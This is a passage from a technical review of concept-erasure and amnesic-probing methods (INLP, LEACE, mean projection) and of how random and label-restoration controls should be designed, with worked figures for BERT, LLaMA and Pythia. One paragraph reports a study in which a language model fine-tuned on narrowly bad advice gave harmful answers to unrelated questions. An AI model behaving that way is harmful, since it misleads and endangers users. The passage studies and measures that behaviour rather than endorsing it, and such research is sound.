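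This explains why the repeat seemed to contradict the original study on fine part of speech. The control had already destroyed nearly everything, so no real removal could do noticeably worse. Under Elazar and colleagues' rule, this counts as no evidence of use, but with 765 random directions deleted, almost any result would have counted the same way. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* describes the same problem with GPT-2 small, which scored 0 percent on an arithmetic task, so disabling a head couldn't lower the score, whatever the head does.

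When accuracy is close to 100 percent, it can hide real damage, as it may for BERT, which scores 94.12 percent with the word visible. The KL divergence of the random control is therefore worth reporting as well.

### When the control is harsher than the test

Elazar and colleagues match the number of directions because they expect each round of INLP to lower the rank by the number of labels. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured the rank and the cosine similarity between each vector and its edited version, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For an orthogonal projection, the cosine similarity equals the square root of the share of squared length that remains, so deleting k random directions should give about √(1 − k/768). The last two columns compare the measured similarities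 with this formula, again with the word visible.

| Removal and property | Directions deleted | Fall in rank | Cosine after removal | Cosine after random control | √(1 − k/768) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, dependency | 779 | 629 | 0.31 | −0.04 | 0 |
| INLP, fine part of speech | 765 | 617 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| INLP, coarse part of speech | 240 | 198 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Mean projection, dependency | 41 | 12 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
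| Mean projection, fine part of speech | 45 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Mean projection, coarse part of speech | 12 | −17 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

INLP's directions overlap, so it removes fewer independent directions than the total count. The overlap is clearest for dependency labels with the word hidden, where removing 738 directions lowered the rank by only 425. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that classifiers from different rounds are at right angles, so the overlap must arise within rounds. INLP ran 18 rounds of 41 classifiers in this case, and each round removed about 24 independent directions on average.

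Random vectors hardly ever overlap in this way, so k of them practically always span k dimensions when k is below 768. The control for those 738 directions therefore removed 96 percent of the squared length, while INLP, with a cosine of 0.50, removed about 75 percent. BERT correctly predicted 16.96 percent of the hidden words after INLP and 9.24 percent after the control, so the control reduced accuracy more than the removal it was supposed to calibrate.

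A fairer control would delete as many random directions as the number of ranks lost in the removal. In the repeat with the word visible, that is 629 directions for dependency labels and 617 for fine part of speech. Neither study ran this control, but the original controls deleted 585 and 738 random directions and left accuracy at 56.47 and 12.31 percent. Accuracy under the fairer control should fall between these figures, and a straight line between them gives about 44 percent for dependency labels and 47 percent for fine part of speech. INLP left accuracy at 8.74 and 14.6 percent. On this estimate, the repeat would have agreed with the original study that both removals do more harm than random ones.

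It is also safer to calculate the rank from the deleted directions than from the edited data. After mean projection for coarse part of speech, the measured rank rose by 17, which is impossible in exact arithmetic because a projection can't create new independent directions. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues suggest that the projection removed noise. A more likely cause is that standard software counts only directions whose strength exceeds a threshold proportional to the strongest direction's strength. Deleting a very strong direction lowers the threshold, so the software counts weak directions it previously ignored.

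### When the control is too lenient

For mean projection and LEACE, the random control errs in the other direction. Their directions are the ones in which the classes differ, and the representations vary far more along them than along a typical direction. From the cosines above, mean projection removed about 31 percent of the squared length for dependency labels, 36 percent for fine part of speech and 17 percent for coarse part of speech. The same numbers of random directions remove 5.3, 5.9 and 1.6 percent. (These are rough figures, because the cosines are averages over words.)

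Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, compared how much variance single directions account for in five language representations. The direction that best predicted a score for the state of mind in a sentence accounted for 1.63 to 4.82 percent of the total variance, while random directions accounted for 0.049 to 0.259 percent.

A huge gap between a learned direction and a random one is therefore less informative than its size suggests. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared the two in 472 concept-model pairs, with ten random directions for each. Deleting the learned direction reduced the separation between examples with and without the concept by 66.3 percent on average, more than 2,500 times the median for random directions. But in a model whose vectors have d dimensions, the random directions removed about 1/d of the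 separation, as the geometry predicts. The experiment shows that the learned direction separates the concept well, which is what it was fitted to do.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied how training a language model on narrowly bad advice can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. After ordinary training, 27.7 percent of its answers to such questions were harmful. The figure fell to 0 when Nadaf deleted up to four directions at each of three layers throughout training, but was 27.5 percent when the deleted directions were random. However, each vector had 5,120 numbers, so deleting the random directions removed less than a tenth of a percent of its squared length. Nadaf acknowledges that the comparison can't separate the effect of deleting these particular directions from the effect of deleting any directions that the model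 measurably uses.

A comparison with random directions can give a different result when those directions are drawn to match the covariance of real representations. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pushed the vectors at a middle layer of GPT-2 small in various directions and measured the KL divergence of its predictions. Directions with matched covariance changed the predictions more than directions drawn without regard to it. Earlier work had looked at sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate a representation as a sum of a few learned features, and their approximation errors had seemed to disturb GPT-2 far more than random changes of the same size. When the errors were compared with the matched directions instead, the difference largely disappeared, though not equally at every layer.

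### Building a better matched control

One remedy is to match how much the control removes as well as how many directions it deletes. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DecodeShare*, tested directions that many tasks share inside language models. They measured a removal by its average removed squared length,

E(Q) = E[‖QQᵀh‖²],

where h is a representation, the columns of Q are the deleted directions (at right angles and of length 1), and QQᵀh is the part of h that the removal takes away. Their controls deleted directions from outside the shared set, with the same number of directions and the same E(Q). Deleting the shared directions made the models' answers much worse, while the matched controls left accuracy near its original level. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) does something similar for features from a sparse autoencoder. It adds randomly chosen features until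 their combined contribution is as long as that of the features under test, within a set tolerance.

The published BERT figures allow a rough version of this check. Mean projection for dependency labels and deletion of 240 random directions both gave a cosine of 0.83, so each removed about 31 percent of the squared length. Accuracy was 79.49 percent after mean projection and 90.21 percent after the random deletion, a gap of 10.7 points. The gap was 14.5 points against the original control, which deleted 41 random directions.

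The result also holds for the other two properties. For fine part of speech, mean projection removed about 36 percent of the squared length and left 65.39 percent accuracy, while the nearest random deletion removed 34 percent and left 89.65 percent. For coarse part of speech, mean projection removed about 17 percent and left 86.87 percent accuracy, while a random deletion of 31 percent left 90.21 percent. The conclusion that these removals do more than random damage therefore holds under a harder control, though with smaller margins.

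This comparison is my-side-of-the-table arithmetic on results that nobody collected for the purpose.

The random deletion also matches mean projection only in the squared length it removes, and it spreads that removal over many more directions. A proper control would match both the squared length and the number of directions, as *DecodeShare* did.

Another control is to shuffle the labels across words, keeping their frequencies, and repeat the whole removal with the shuffled labels. With mean projection, the means of the shuffled classes differ only by chance, and chance differences are largest in the directions where the vectors vary most. This control should therefore resemble Lee and Heimersheim's matched directions without extra tuning. INLP would stop at once because no classifier can learn shuffled labels, so the researcher would have to fix the number of rounds in advance.

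Zhao ran a control of this kind on one sentence-embedding model, where a linear probe explained 79.1 percent of the variation in the score. Deleting the learned direction reduced this to 49.9 percent, while deleting a direction learned from shuffled scores reduced it only to 78.9 percent. The shuffled-score direction carried much less variance than the real one, so the control was still lenient. Its variance was probably low because Zhao took it from regression weights rather than class means, and regression weights favour low-variance directions when the labels are noise.

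In Hewitt and Liang's scheme for shuffling labels, every occurrence of a word gets the same random label. Elazar and colleagues tried this and advise against it, because removing such labels erases information about which word it is. BERT needs that information, so its accuracy fell faster than when they removed random directions, though more slowly than when they removed the real properties.

A single random draw also doesn't show how much the control varies. If a real removal does more harm than all m random draws, the p-value can be no smaller than 1/(m + 1), which is 0.5 for one draw and 0.05 for 19. Nadaf used three training runs but drew the random directions only once, so the runs don't show how much the result depends on the draw. *LEACE* drew a new random subspace for every batch of text and averaged the results.

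Dobrzeniecka and colleagues say that their other runs gave results similar to the one they report, and their table allows a partial check. The controls for mean projection and LEACE delete the same number of random directions, so they are effectively two draws of the same control, and they differ by at most 0.27 points. The real removals cause drops of 4 to 29 points, so more draws would be unlikely to change the conclusions about these two methods. The conclusions about INLP are less certain, because changing the number of rounds changes both the removal and the control.

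### The label-restoration control

A removal may also do more harm than random directions because it deleted something else that BERT needs. To test this, Elazar and colleagues give the property back and see whether accuracy returns. They call this the selectivity control. It has four steps:

1. Attach 32 numbers to each edited vector that stand for the word's true label. Each label has its own set of 32, which starts out random.
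2. Extend BERT's output layer with new weights, because it expects 768 numbers and now receives 800.
3. Train the label vectors and the output layer to predict words, and keep the rest of BERT frozen.
4. Compare the accuracy with that of the intact model.

If accuracy returns when the model is given the property's labels, losing the property is enough to explain the drop. If it doesn't, the removal also deleted something that the labels can't replace. Elazar and colleagues add that a full recovery doesn't prove that only the property was removed, since the trained layer may use the labels to make up for unrelated damage.

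The table gives the percentage of visible words predicted correctly after restoration.

| Removal | Dependency labels | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 73.78 | 92.68 | 97.26 |
| INLP, repeat | 87.06 | 92.23 | 96.56 |
| Mean projection | 96.75 | 96.81 | 96.80 |
| LEACE | 96.58 | 96.83 | 96.79 |

Most of these figures are higher than the intact model's 94.12 percent, so the baseline should be higher too. In a separate test, Elazar and colleagues found that adding the labels to intact vectors and training in the same way raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points, which makes the fair baseline about 97 to 98 percent. Mean projection and LEACE fall short of it by at most about 1.5 points. INLP falls short by about 4 to 6 points for fine part of speech and by 10 to 24 for dependency labels, so it clearly deleted more than the labels can restore.

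Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also report how much accuracy the labels add, for example 96.47 points after LEACE for dependency labels. This number overstates the labels' effect. To attach the labels, they had to remove part of BERT's output stage, and without it the edited model scored only 0.11 percent. With the output stage intact, the same edit left accuracy at 86.82 percent. Most of the 96.47 points therefore come from training a new output layer to replace the missing part.

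Neither study trained a new output layer on the edited vectors without also adding the labels. Training alone could recover a lot of the lost performance. When the word is visible, a vector that has lost 40 of its 768 directions probably still identifies the word, and a new layer can learn to read it from what remains. After restoration, the scores for mean projection and LEACE differ by less than 0.2 points, compared with 3 to 7 points before, as we would expect if the new layer adapts to either edit.

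A better design would train the output layer separately on intact and edited vectors, each with and without labels. Suppose the intact vectors give 95 percent without labels and 97.5 with them, and the edited vectors give 88 and 97. The labels then add 2.5 points to the intact vectors and 9 to the edited ones. The 6.5-point difference estimates the damage from the missing property. The remaining half-point gap between 97 and 97.5 estimates the damage that the labels can't repair.

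Restoration is harder to interpret when the word is hidden, because the true label gives BERT information about the answer that it would otherwise have to infer. In the original study, restoring coarse part of speech after INLP gave 66.49 percent, almost ten points more than the intact model's 56.98. Restoring fine part of speech gave 59.51, also above the intact model, yet Elazar and colleagues count this as an incomplete recovery. They don't report a result for intact vectors with labels in this setting, so the size of the shortfall is unknown.

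## Correlated properties and false positives

Removing a property can hurt a model more than removing random directions does and still give a false positive, because the deleted directions may also encode a correlated property. For example, removing grammatical relations may also delete information about word order, which would hurt a model that uses word order but not grammatical relations.

### Why a probe uses the wrong feature

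Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that this can happen even under ideal conditions. They consider a classifier with a main task, such as predicting a person's profession, and a concept to be removed, such as gender. They assume that the representation splits into separate task features and concept features, where the concept features are those that change when the concept changes in the text. Each set is sufficient for its own prediction, so a gender probe can't become more accurate by using the task features.

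A small example with two numbers (m, p) shows why the probe uses them anyway. The sign of m gives the profession, positive for nurses and negative for surgeons, and the sign of p gives the gender, positive for women. Some biographies contain more cues to gender than others, so p varies in size. Half the people are women, and for each woman (m, p) there is a man (−m, −p). The frozen profession classifier uses only m, so it doesn't use gender and is always right.

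| Women | Share of women (%) | (m, p) | After deleting (1, 2) | Classifier's answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses, few gender cues | 40 | (1, 1) | (0.4, −0.2) | Nurse |
| Nurses, many gender cues | 40 | (1, 3) | (−0.4, 0.2) | Surgeon |
| Surgeons | 20 | (−1, 2) | (−1.6, 0.8) | Surgeon |

A probe that uses only p predicts gender without error, and the closest points are at distance 1 from its boundary. A probe with weights (1, 2) also makes no errors, but its closest points are at distance 3/√5, or about 1.34. A maximum-margin probe maximizes this smallest distance, so it has weights (1, 2) and uses profession to predict gender. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if it is trained for long enough on linearly separable classes.

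Kumar and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the task features also separate the two genders among the points closest to the clean probe's boundary. Here those are the female nurses at (1, 1) and the male surgeons at (−1, −1). The proof tilts the clean probe slightly towards the task features. Tilting by a small angle θ reduces the clean part of the score by a fraction of about θ²/2, but adds an amount proportional to θ for these closest points. If the tilt is small enough, the gain is larger than the loss, and the points that were farther from the boundary remain farther away. The argument depends on where the points lie, not on how many there are.

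### What INLP does with such a probe

INLP deletes the direction of the probe's weights, so it deletes the wrong direction when the probe is tilted. Deleting (1, 2) changes m to (4m − 2p)/5, which mixes gender into the profession classifier's input. The classifier didn't depend on gender before, but now it labels female nurses with many gender cues as surgeons, and its accuracy falls from 100 to 60 percent, as the table shows.

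Kumar and colleagues prove that later rounds can't undo this mixing. Each round whose probe finds a new direction also shortens the vectors, so enough rounds can destroy everything in the representation. In the example, a second probe still predicts gender correctly for 60 percent of people, so INLP deletes the remaining direction, and the profession classifier can do no better than chance.

### Testing classifiers that ignore the concept

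To see whether real classifiers fail in this way, Kumar and colleagues built "clean" ones that should not use the concept. They trained each classifier only on examples with a single value of the concept, such as tweets by women, so the concept could not help with the task. They then froze the classifier and its encoder and ran INLP on data in which task and concept were correlated. They measured this correlation by κ, the share of examples with the more common pairing of task and concept labels, which ranges from 0.5 (no correlation) to 1. If INLP removed only the concept, a clean classifier's accuracy would not change.

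| Dataset | Main task | Concept removed | Accuracy after many rounds of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | Does the text contain a number word? | Length of the text | 50% at every κ |
| MultiNLI | Does the second sentence contradict the first? | Negation words in the second sentence | About 50% for κ above 0.5 |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Below 60% for κ above 0.5 |
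| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet's sentiment positive? | Author's race, inferred from dialect and location | Below 60% for κ above 0.5 |

The experiments on the three real datasets used RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, and runs with BERT gave similar results. Accuracy fell faster when the correlation was stronger. At κ = 0.5, probes on the real data scored about 50 percent from the start, which suggests that the clean representations held little information about the concept. At higher κ, the probes scored roughly κ because they predicted the concept from the task features. INLP then deleted those features.

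A researcher who applied amnesic probing to these classifiers would see a large drop and conclude that the classifiers use the concept. The random-direction control would probably not prevent this mistake. The RoBERTa experiments ran about 19 rounds with two-label probes, which delete at most 38 of 768 directions. Deleting 38 random directions removes about 5 percent of a vector's squared length on average, and deletions of that size hardly affect BERT.

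Stopping INLP early doesn't solve the problem either. In the synthetic data, number-word texts are longer because they contain ten extra copies of a filler word, so the researchers could change only the length. At κ = 0.8, the clean classifier's accuracy first dropped in the seventh round. By then, changing the length shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal. Adversarial training, the approach behind CausaLM, also made clean classifiers rely on the concept.

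### Does the criticism apply to frozen models and other edits?

Canby and colleagues raise two objections to this evidence. They write that earlier studies showed such failures only when the model could train further after the removal, whereas causal probing concerns what an existing model does. They also point out that the studies covered only linear removal, not nonlinear edits or edits that change a property's value.

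Kumar and colleagues kept the classifier frozen in their main INLP experiments, so the first objection is wrong about those. They retrained it after each round only in a separate experiment, where the damage was milder, though accuracy still dropped by more than 20 percent for κ above 0.8. A better objection is that they tested small classifiers, each trained for one task. Nobody can train a clean version of BERT for predicting words in general, because ordinary text never holds part of speech constant. So the experiments show that INLP can produce false positives, but not how many published BERT results are false positives.

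The second objection is correct, but the other edits may not be any safer. AlterRep takes its directions from the same classifiers as INLP, so it inherits any bias towards correlated features. Canby and colleagues deliberately left the natural correlations in the data they used to fit the edits. In their tests, AlterRep and the nonlinear edits disturbed the other noun's number more than INLP did.

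### Which results carry over to LEACE

LEACE doesn't train a probe, so the proof about maximum-margin probes does not apply to it. It deletes the difference between the class means, and in the example that difference includes profession. Because 80 percent of the women are nurses and 80 percent of the men are surgeons, the women average (0.6, 2) and the men average (−0.6, −2), so LEACE deletes the direction (0.6, 2). If gender and profession were unrelated, the direction would be (0, 2), and m would stay intact.

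Every linear edit that achieves linear guardedness has this problem. Guardedness requires equal class means, so the edit must make the average of m the same for women and men, even though the classifier that uses m ignores gender. LEACE makes the smallest change that does this, but the change cannot be zero when profession and gender are correlated.

The next table gives the accuracy of the example's frozen profession classifier for different values of κ, here the share of women who are nurses and of men who are surgeons. At every κ, half of these majority cases have few gender cues and half have many.

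| κ | INLP, one round (%) | INLP, two rounds (%) | LEACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 55 | 50 | 55 |

When the labels are unrelated, LEACE does no harm but INLP still does, because its maximum-margin probe depends on where the points lie, not on how often they occur. At κ = 0.8, LEACE leaves accuracy at 100 percent but cuts the classifier's score for female nurses with many gender cues from 1 to 0.09, a drop that a continuous measure would detect. At κ = 0.9, this score turns negative, so a classifier that ignores gender appears to depend on it.

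The label-restoration control would not expose this false positive. LEACE shifts m by an amount that depends on gender, so a new output layer that receives the true gender can correct the shift and get every profession right. This recovery would seem to confirm that the classifier needed the gender information it lost. The control works better after two rounds of INLP, which leave nothing in the vector, so the gender labels alone can restore accuracy only to κ.

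Removing one property can also damage an uncorrelated one if the model represents both along the same axis. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studies a small network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. The features occur independently, but the network represents two of them, A and B, as opposite directions on one axis. Fitting LEACE to remove B raised the average reconstruction error for A from 0.0203 to 0.0440. Removing B's direction directly had almost the same effect.

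They also calculate how much a linear edit must lengthen some vectors to delete one of two features with overlapping directions and leave the other unchanged. If the cosine between the directions is ρ, the factor is at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is about 2.3 for ρ = 0.9. If the directions coincide or are exactly opposite, no such edit exists, and changing the data used to fit the edit can't help because the overlap is in the model.

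### Balancing the data

When the target property's labels are correlated with another property's, a researcher can fit the edit on a subsample in which the two properties are independent. In the LEACE example, this balancing gives the first row of the table, where the classifier keeps its full accuracy.

Balancing can discard a lot of data. If the majority and minority cases each divide equally between two combinations of labels, the balanced sample keeps a share 2(1 − κ) of the original. At κ = 0.9, that is 2,000 of 10,000 examples, and at κ = 0.99 only 200. Each additional property multiplies the number of combinations, and the researcher needs labels for every property. Some pairs of properties can't be balanced at all, such as part of speech and word identity, because many words have only one part of speech.

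Using equal numbers of examples with and without the concept is easier but doesn't solve the problem. *Probing the Probes* (2025) trained linear probes on such balanced data, and the probes often reached high accuracy while relying heavily on features that only correlate with the concept.

A researcher who fits the removal on balanced data should also use balanced data to test the new probe that checks it. In the example, when LEACE is fitted on balanced data, it sets p to 0 and keeps m. On the original data with κ = 0.9, a new probe can still predict gender from profession and be right 90 percent of the time. By the usual check, this removal would look incomplete, although it deleted exactly the right direction.

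### Clean classifiers and other labelled properties

Kumar and colleagues recommend the clean-classifier experiment as a routine check, since a good removal method should not change a classifier that ignores the concept. The result can also serve as a baseline. Suppose removing gender lowers a model's accuracy by 20 points and the same procedure lowers a clean classifier's by 12. Then at most about 8 points are evidence that the model uses gender.

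The check requires training a second classifier, whose representations may differ from those of the first. The second classifier may also not be perfectly clean, because a feature that is constant during training acts like an added constant in the score, so training need not set its weight to exactly zero. In some of their other experiments, Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem by training the clean classifier on data with κ = 0.5.

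They also propose a test that doesn't edit the representation. It uses the minority cases, such as male nurses, where a classifier that relies on the correlation should do worse. Their spuriousness score is

ψ = |1 − (accuracy on minority cases) / (clean classifier's accuracy on minority cases)|.

If the classifier gets 60 percent of the minority-group cases right and a clean classifier gets 80 percent, ψ is 0.25. On synthetic data, where the effect of changing the concept could be measured directly, ψ had correlations of 0.83 and 0.95 with that effect in two versions of the experiment. Computing ψ requires labels for both the task and the concept, and a minority group large enough to test.

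Selectivity scores like those of Canby and colleagues are another check, but they cover only properties that someone has thought of and labelled.

SPLICE, the edit from Holstege and colleagues that protects a second label, is poorly suited to this purpose. It preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label, so it also preserves the covariance between that label and any fixed linear score, whether the score relies on profession or gender. A test that measured profession accuracy after SPLICE would therefore tend to find no effect even if the classifier used gender.

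### Correlational and counterfactual erasure

Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, argue that requiring the rest of the representation to contain no information about a property is the wrong goal when properties are correlated. In their example, one axis encodes a verb's number and the other encodes which verb it is. The verb is "goes" with probability 0.7 and "walk" with probability 0.3, so "go" is always singular and "walk" is always plural. Deleting the number axis is the right edit, but the other axis still identifies the verb, so all 0.88 bits of information about number remain. Removing that information would require deleting the other axis too.

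Guerner and colleagues therefore measure the information after breaking the correlation. They split each representation into the part that the edit deletes and the part that it keeps. They then combine the kept part from one text with deleted parts from many others, and have the language model predict the next word from each combination. If the kept part still affects whether the model predicts a singular or plural verb, it contains information about grammatical number that the model can use. They call the result counterfactual because the combinations need not occur in any real text, whereas the correlational measure keeps the two parts of each text's representation together.

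They used LEACE to find a single direction for verbal number in English and for grammatical gender in French. The table shows what share of the information about the property the edit erased, by each measure. The last column shows what share of the other information about the next word survived.

| Property | Model | Erased, correlational | Erased, counterfactual | Other information kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
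| Verbal number | GPT-2 large | 0.69 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Verbal number | Llama 2 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.05 |
| Grammatical gender | French GPT-2 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.95 |

For GPT-2 large and the French model, some of the information that seemed to survive the edit came from correlated features. For Llama 2 the two measures agree. The gaps are modest compared with the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.08. The last column bears directly on false positives, and for verbal number it shows practically no loss of other information. (These are sampling estimates, so a value can exceed 1.)

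Even by the counterfactual measure, LEACE left about a quarter of the information about number and more than two fifths of the information about gender. Guerner and colleagues could not tell whether correlations had led LEACE to a slightly wrong direction or whether the models encode part of the property nonlinearly. They also could not search for the best direction by their measure, because computing the measure exactly requires sums over all possible representations.

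Guerner and colleagues also replaced the deleted part of a representation with the corresponding part from texts with a chosen grammatical number. Both English models then preferred the verb form with that number almost as often as they had originally preferred the correct form. The replacement failed for French gender, where the models' choices matched the chosen gender less often than they had matched the correct gender after erasure alone. Guerner and colleagues attribute this failure to the French model, which is smaller and was trained on less text than the English models.

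## Findings on syntactic properties

Most amnesic probing experiments have targeted syntax, the way words combine into sentences. The first ones used BERT and INLP, the removal method most prone to damaging other information. Later studies used gentler edits, larger models and narrower tasks, and changed several of the conclusions.

### Phrase boundaries in BERT

Elazar and colleagues' clearest null result was for phrase boundaries. With the word visible, a linear probe on BERT's last layer detects them with 83 to 85 percent accuracy, about 25 points above guessing. Removing information about phrase starts raised BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.00 to 94.21 percent, and removing information about phrase ends raised it to 94.32 percent. Random deletions of the same size lowered it to 93.75 and 93.86 percent, respectively.

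Amnesic Probing concludes that BERT doesn't need phrase boundaries at this point in the network, and that the information even slightly hurts it. The first claim is well supported. INLP tends to delete too much, so if removal doesn't hurt performance, that is good evidence that the output step doesn't use the phrase-boundary information a linear probe finds. The second claim is weaker, because the gains from removal are 0.21 and 0.32 points, and when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated these experiments, two random draws of the same control differed by up to 0.27.

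The null result is also limited to the case where the word is visible. There, BERT only has to reproduce the word, which does not obviously require knowing where phrases begin. With the word hidden, the same removals lowered accuracy by 0.82 points for phrase starts and 1.52 for phrase ends, compared with 0.25 and 0.44 for random deletions. The KL divergence was about three times that of the control. When the edits were made at earlier layers, again with the word hidden, removing phrase starts did the most harm at layers 5 and 7, and removing phrase ends did the most at layer 6. These effects are small, but they suggest that BERT makes some use of phrase boundaries in its middle layers and has little need for them by the end.

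### Part of speech and function words

Removing information about coarse part of speech at the last layer lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words from 56.98 to 33.28 percent. Elazar and colleagues then split this result by the part of speech of the hidden word.

| Missing word | Intact BERT (%) | 240 random directions removed (%) | Part of speech removed (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
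| Particle | 96.40 | 95.71 | 18.74 | 77.7 |
| Conjunction | 78.01 | 72.94 | 4.28 | 73.7 |
| Determiner | 82.29 | 83.53 | 16.64 | 65.7 |
| Pronoun | 70.29 | 61.93 | 33.23 | 37.1 |
| Adposition | 73.80 | 72.21 | 37.86 | 35.9 |
| Verb | 46.72 | 44.85 | 34.99 | 11.7 |
| Noun | 42.91 | 38.94 | 34.26 | 8.7 |

Accuracy fell far more on function words such as "the", "and" and "to" than on nouns and verbs. BERT kept 80 percent of its correct predictions for nouns and 75 percent for verbs, but only 20 percent for determiners and 5 percent for conjunctions, so the difference isn't due only to BERT having more correct function words to lose.

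English has few determiners, so a model that identifies the missing word as a determiner will often be right if it predicts "the". Narrowing the candidates to nouns still leaves thousands. Part of speech therefore helps much more in predicting function words than in predicting nouns.

The errors are the kind a model should make if it has lost the distinction between word classes. Elazar and colleagues report that "and", "of" and "a" turned into "rotate", "say" and "final" in the sentences they inspected. They also ran an automatic tagger over BERT's predictions for 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks. It tagged 200 of the predictions as nouns or verbs before the removal and 3,982, nearly a third, afterwards.

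However, the same pattern could arise even if BERT does not use word classes. For a class with very few members, the direction that separates it from other words nearly coincides with the direction that identifies its most common word. Deleting the "determiner" direction therefore also deletes much of the information that identifies "the", which BERT needs regardless. When the word is visible, removing coarse part of speech with LEACE causes a much smaller drop than removing it with INLP, so the drops in the table are probably too large. The contrast between function words and content words is more reliable than the size of either drop.

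### Probe accuracy and importance

Elazar and colleagues' best-known conclusion is that a probe's accuracy doesn't show how much a property matters to the model. Of the six properties, named entities had the highest probe accuracy and dependency labels the lowest, yet removing dependency labels did the most damage. They report a Spearman correlation (which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1) of "8.5" between probe accuracy and damage, with a p-value of 0.871. The 8.5 must be a percentage. Recomputing the correlation from their results gives an absolute value of 0.086, and a correlation that weak among six items has a p-value of about 0.87.

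Six properties are too few to settle whether probe performance predicts the damage done by removal, because the correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to differ significantly from zero. The correlation also depends on how we score the probes. Raw accuracy favours named entities, because most words aren't part of a name. If we instead rank the properties by how far the probe improves on guessing, the correlation rises from near zero to 0.77, which is still not significant.

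A bigger difficulty is that removing a property did more damage when INLP had to delete more directions. The six properties rank in the same order on both measures, from most to least: dependency labels, fine part of speech, coarse part of speech, named entities, phrase starts, phrase ends. The random control shows that the number of directions doesn't fully explain the damage, but these six results can't separate a property's importance from the size of the edit needed to remove it.

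The general point has better support from *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), a study of 32 openly available language models. It found that how well probes recovered the grammatical structure of sentences did not predict how well a model distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in targeted tests. This evidence is correlational, since the study didn't remove any properties from the models, but it covers many more models and doesn't depend on INLP.

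### Where in BERT part of speech matters

In 2019, Tenney, Das and Pavlick proposed that BERT processes language in the order of a traditional pipeline, with part of speech in the early layers, then grammatical relations, then meaning. They used probes, which show where each kind of information is easiest to extract. Elazar and colleagues tested this proposal by removing coarse part of speech from one layer at a time. With the word visible, a probe could read part of speech with over 80 percent accuracy at every layer, but removing it had by far the largest effect at layer 11, where it lowered BERT's accuracy by 41 points. They take this as evidence against the pipeline account.

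*LEACE* repeated the experiment with visible words and an edit that deletes 17 directions instead of INLP's 360. Removing part of speech hardly affected BERT's accuracy or loss up to layer 8, and the largest drop came at layer 11, as it had when Elazar and colleagues used INLP. In the *LEACE* experiment, however, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6. The layer-11 peak therefore holds up under a gentler edit, but INLP's profile appears to depend on how it is run.

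Even a reliable peak at layer 11 doesn't refute the pipeline account. Later layers can largely rebuild the part of speech of a visible word after an early removal, so removing it early does little damage even if the early layers use it heavily. By layer 11, almost no layers remain to rebuild it. The removal profile shows where damage goes unrepaired, while the probe profile shows where information is easy to extract. A property could become available at layer 2, be used by several layers and still show its largest removal effect at layer 11. Tenney and colleagues also worked with a different version of BERT, BERT-large, which has twice as many layers.

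When the word was masked, removing part-of-speech information hurt BERT's predictions most around layer 3 and again at layer 12. The peak at layer 12 is easy to understand, because BERT has little opportunity to recover the lost information before it predicts the word. The peak at layer 3 is odd, because a probe can accurately extract a masked word's part of speech only towards the last layers, so there should be little of it to remove at layer 3. INLP may have deleted something else that BERT needs to predict the word from its context, such as the word's position. Repeating the masked-word experiment with LEACE would test this.

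### Scrubbing part of speech from LLaMA and Pythia

Concept scrubbing repeats the removal at every layer, which gives the model less chance to rebuild the property. *LEACE* applied it to three LLaMA and four Pythia models. The table gives the loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

| Model | Intact | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies |
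|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

*LEACE* presents these results as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. The LLaMA results initially appear to support this. The intact 7B model beats the frequency predictor by 2.21 bits per byte, and scrubbing removes 1.04 bits per byte, nearly half of that advantage. The 30B model loses nearly 60 percent of its advantage. Random erasure has no visible effect on any LLaMA model.

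After scrubbing with LEACE, three of the four Pythia models predict text worse than the frequency predictor. For a four-byte token with typical loss, the intact Pythia 12B model gives the correct token a probability of about 0.18, the frequency predictor about 0.0006, and the scrubbed model about 0.00014.

Losing information can't by itself push a model below this baseline, so the scrubbed models must be confidently wrong. This happens when the frozen layers make bad predictions from vectors unlike any in their training. It probably also happens to some extent in models that stay above the baseline, but we can't tell from the loss how much. The 1.04 bits that LLaMA 7B loses are therefore better read as an upper limit on the effect of removing linear part-of-speech information than as a measurement of it.

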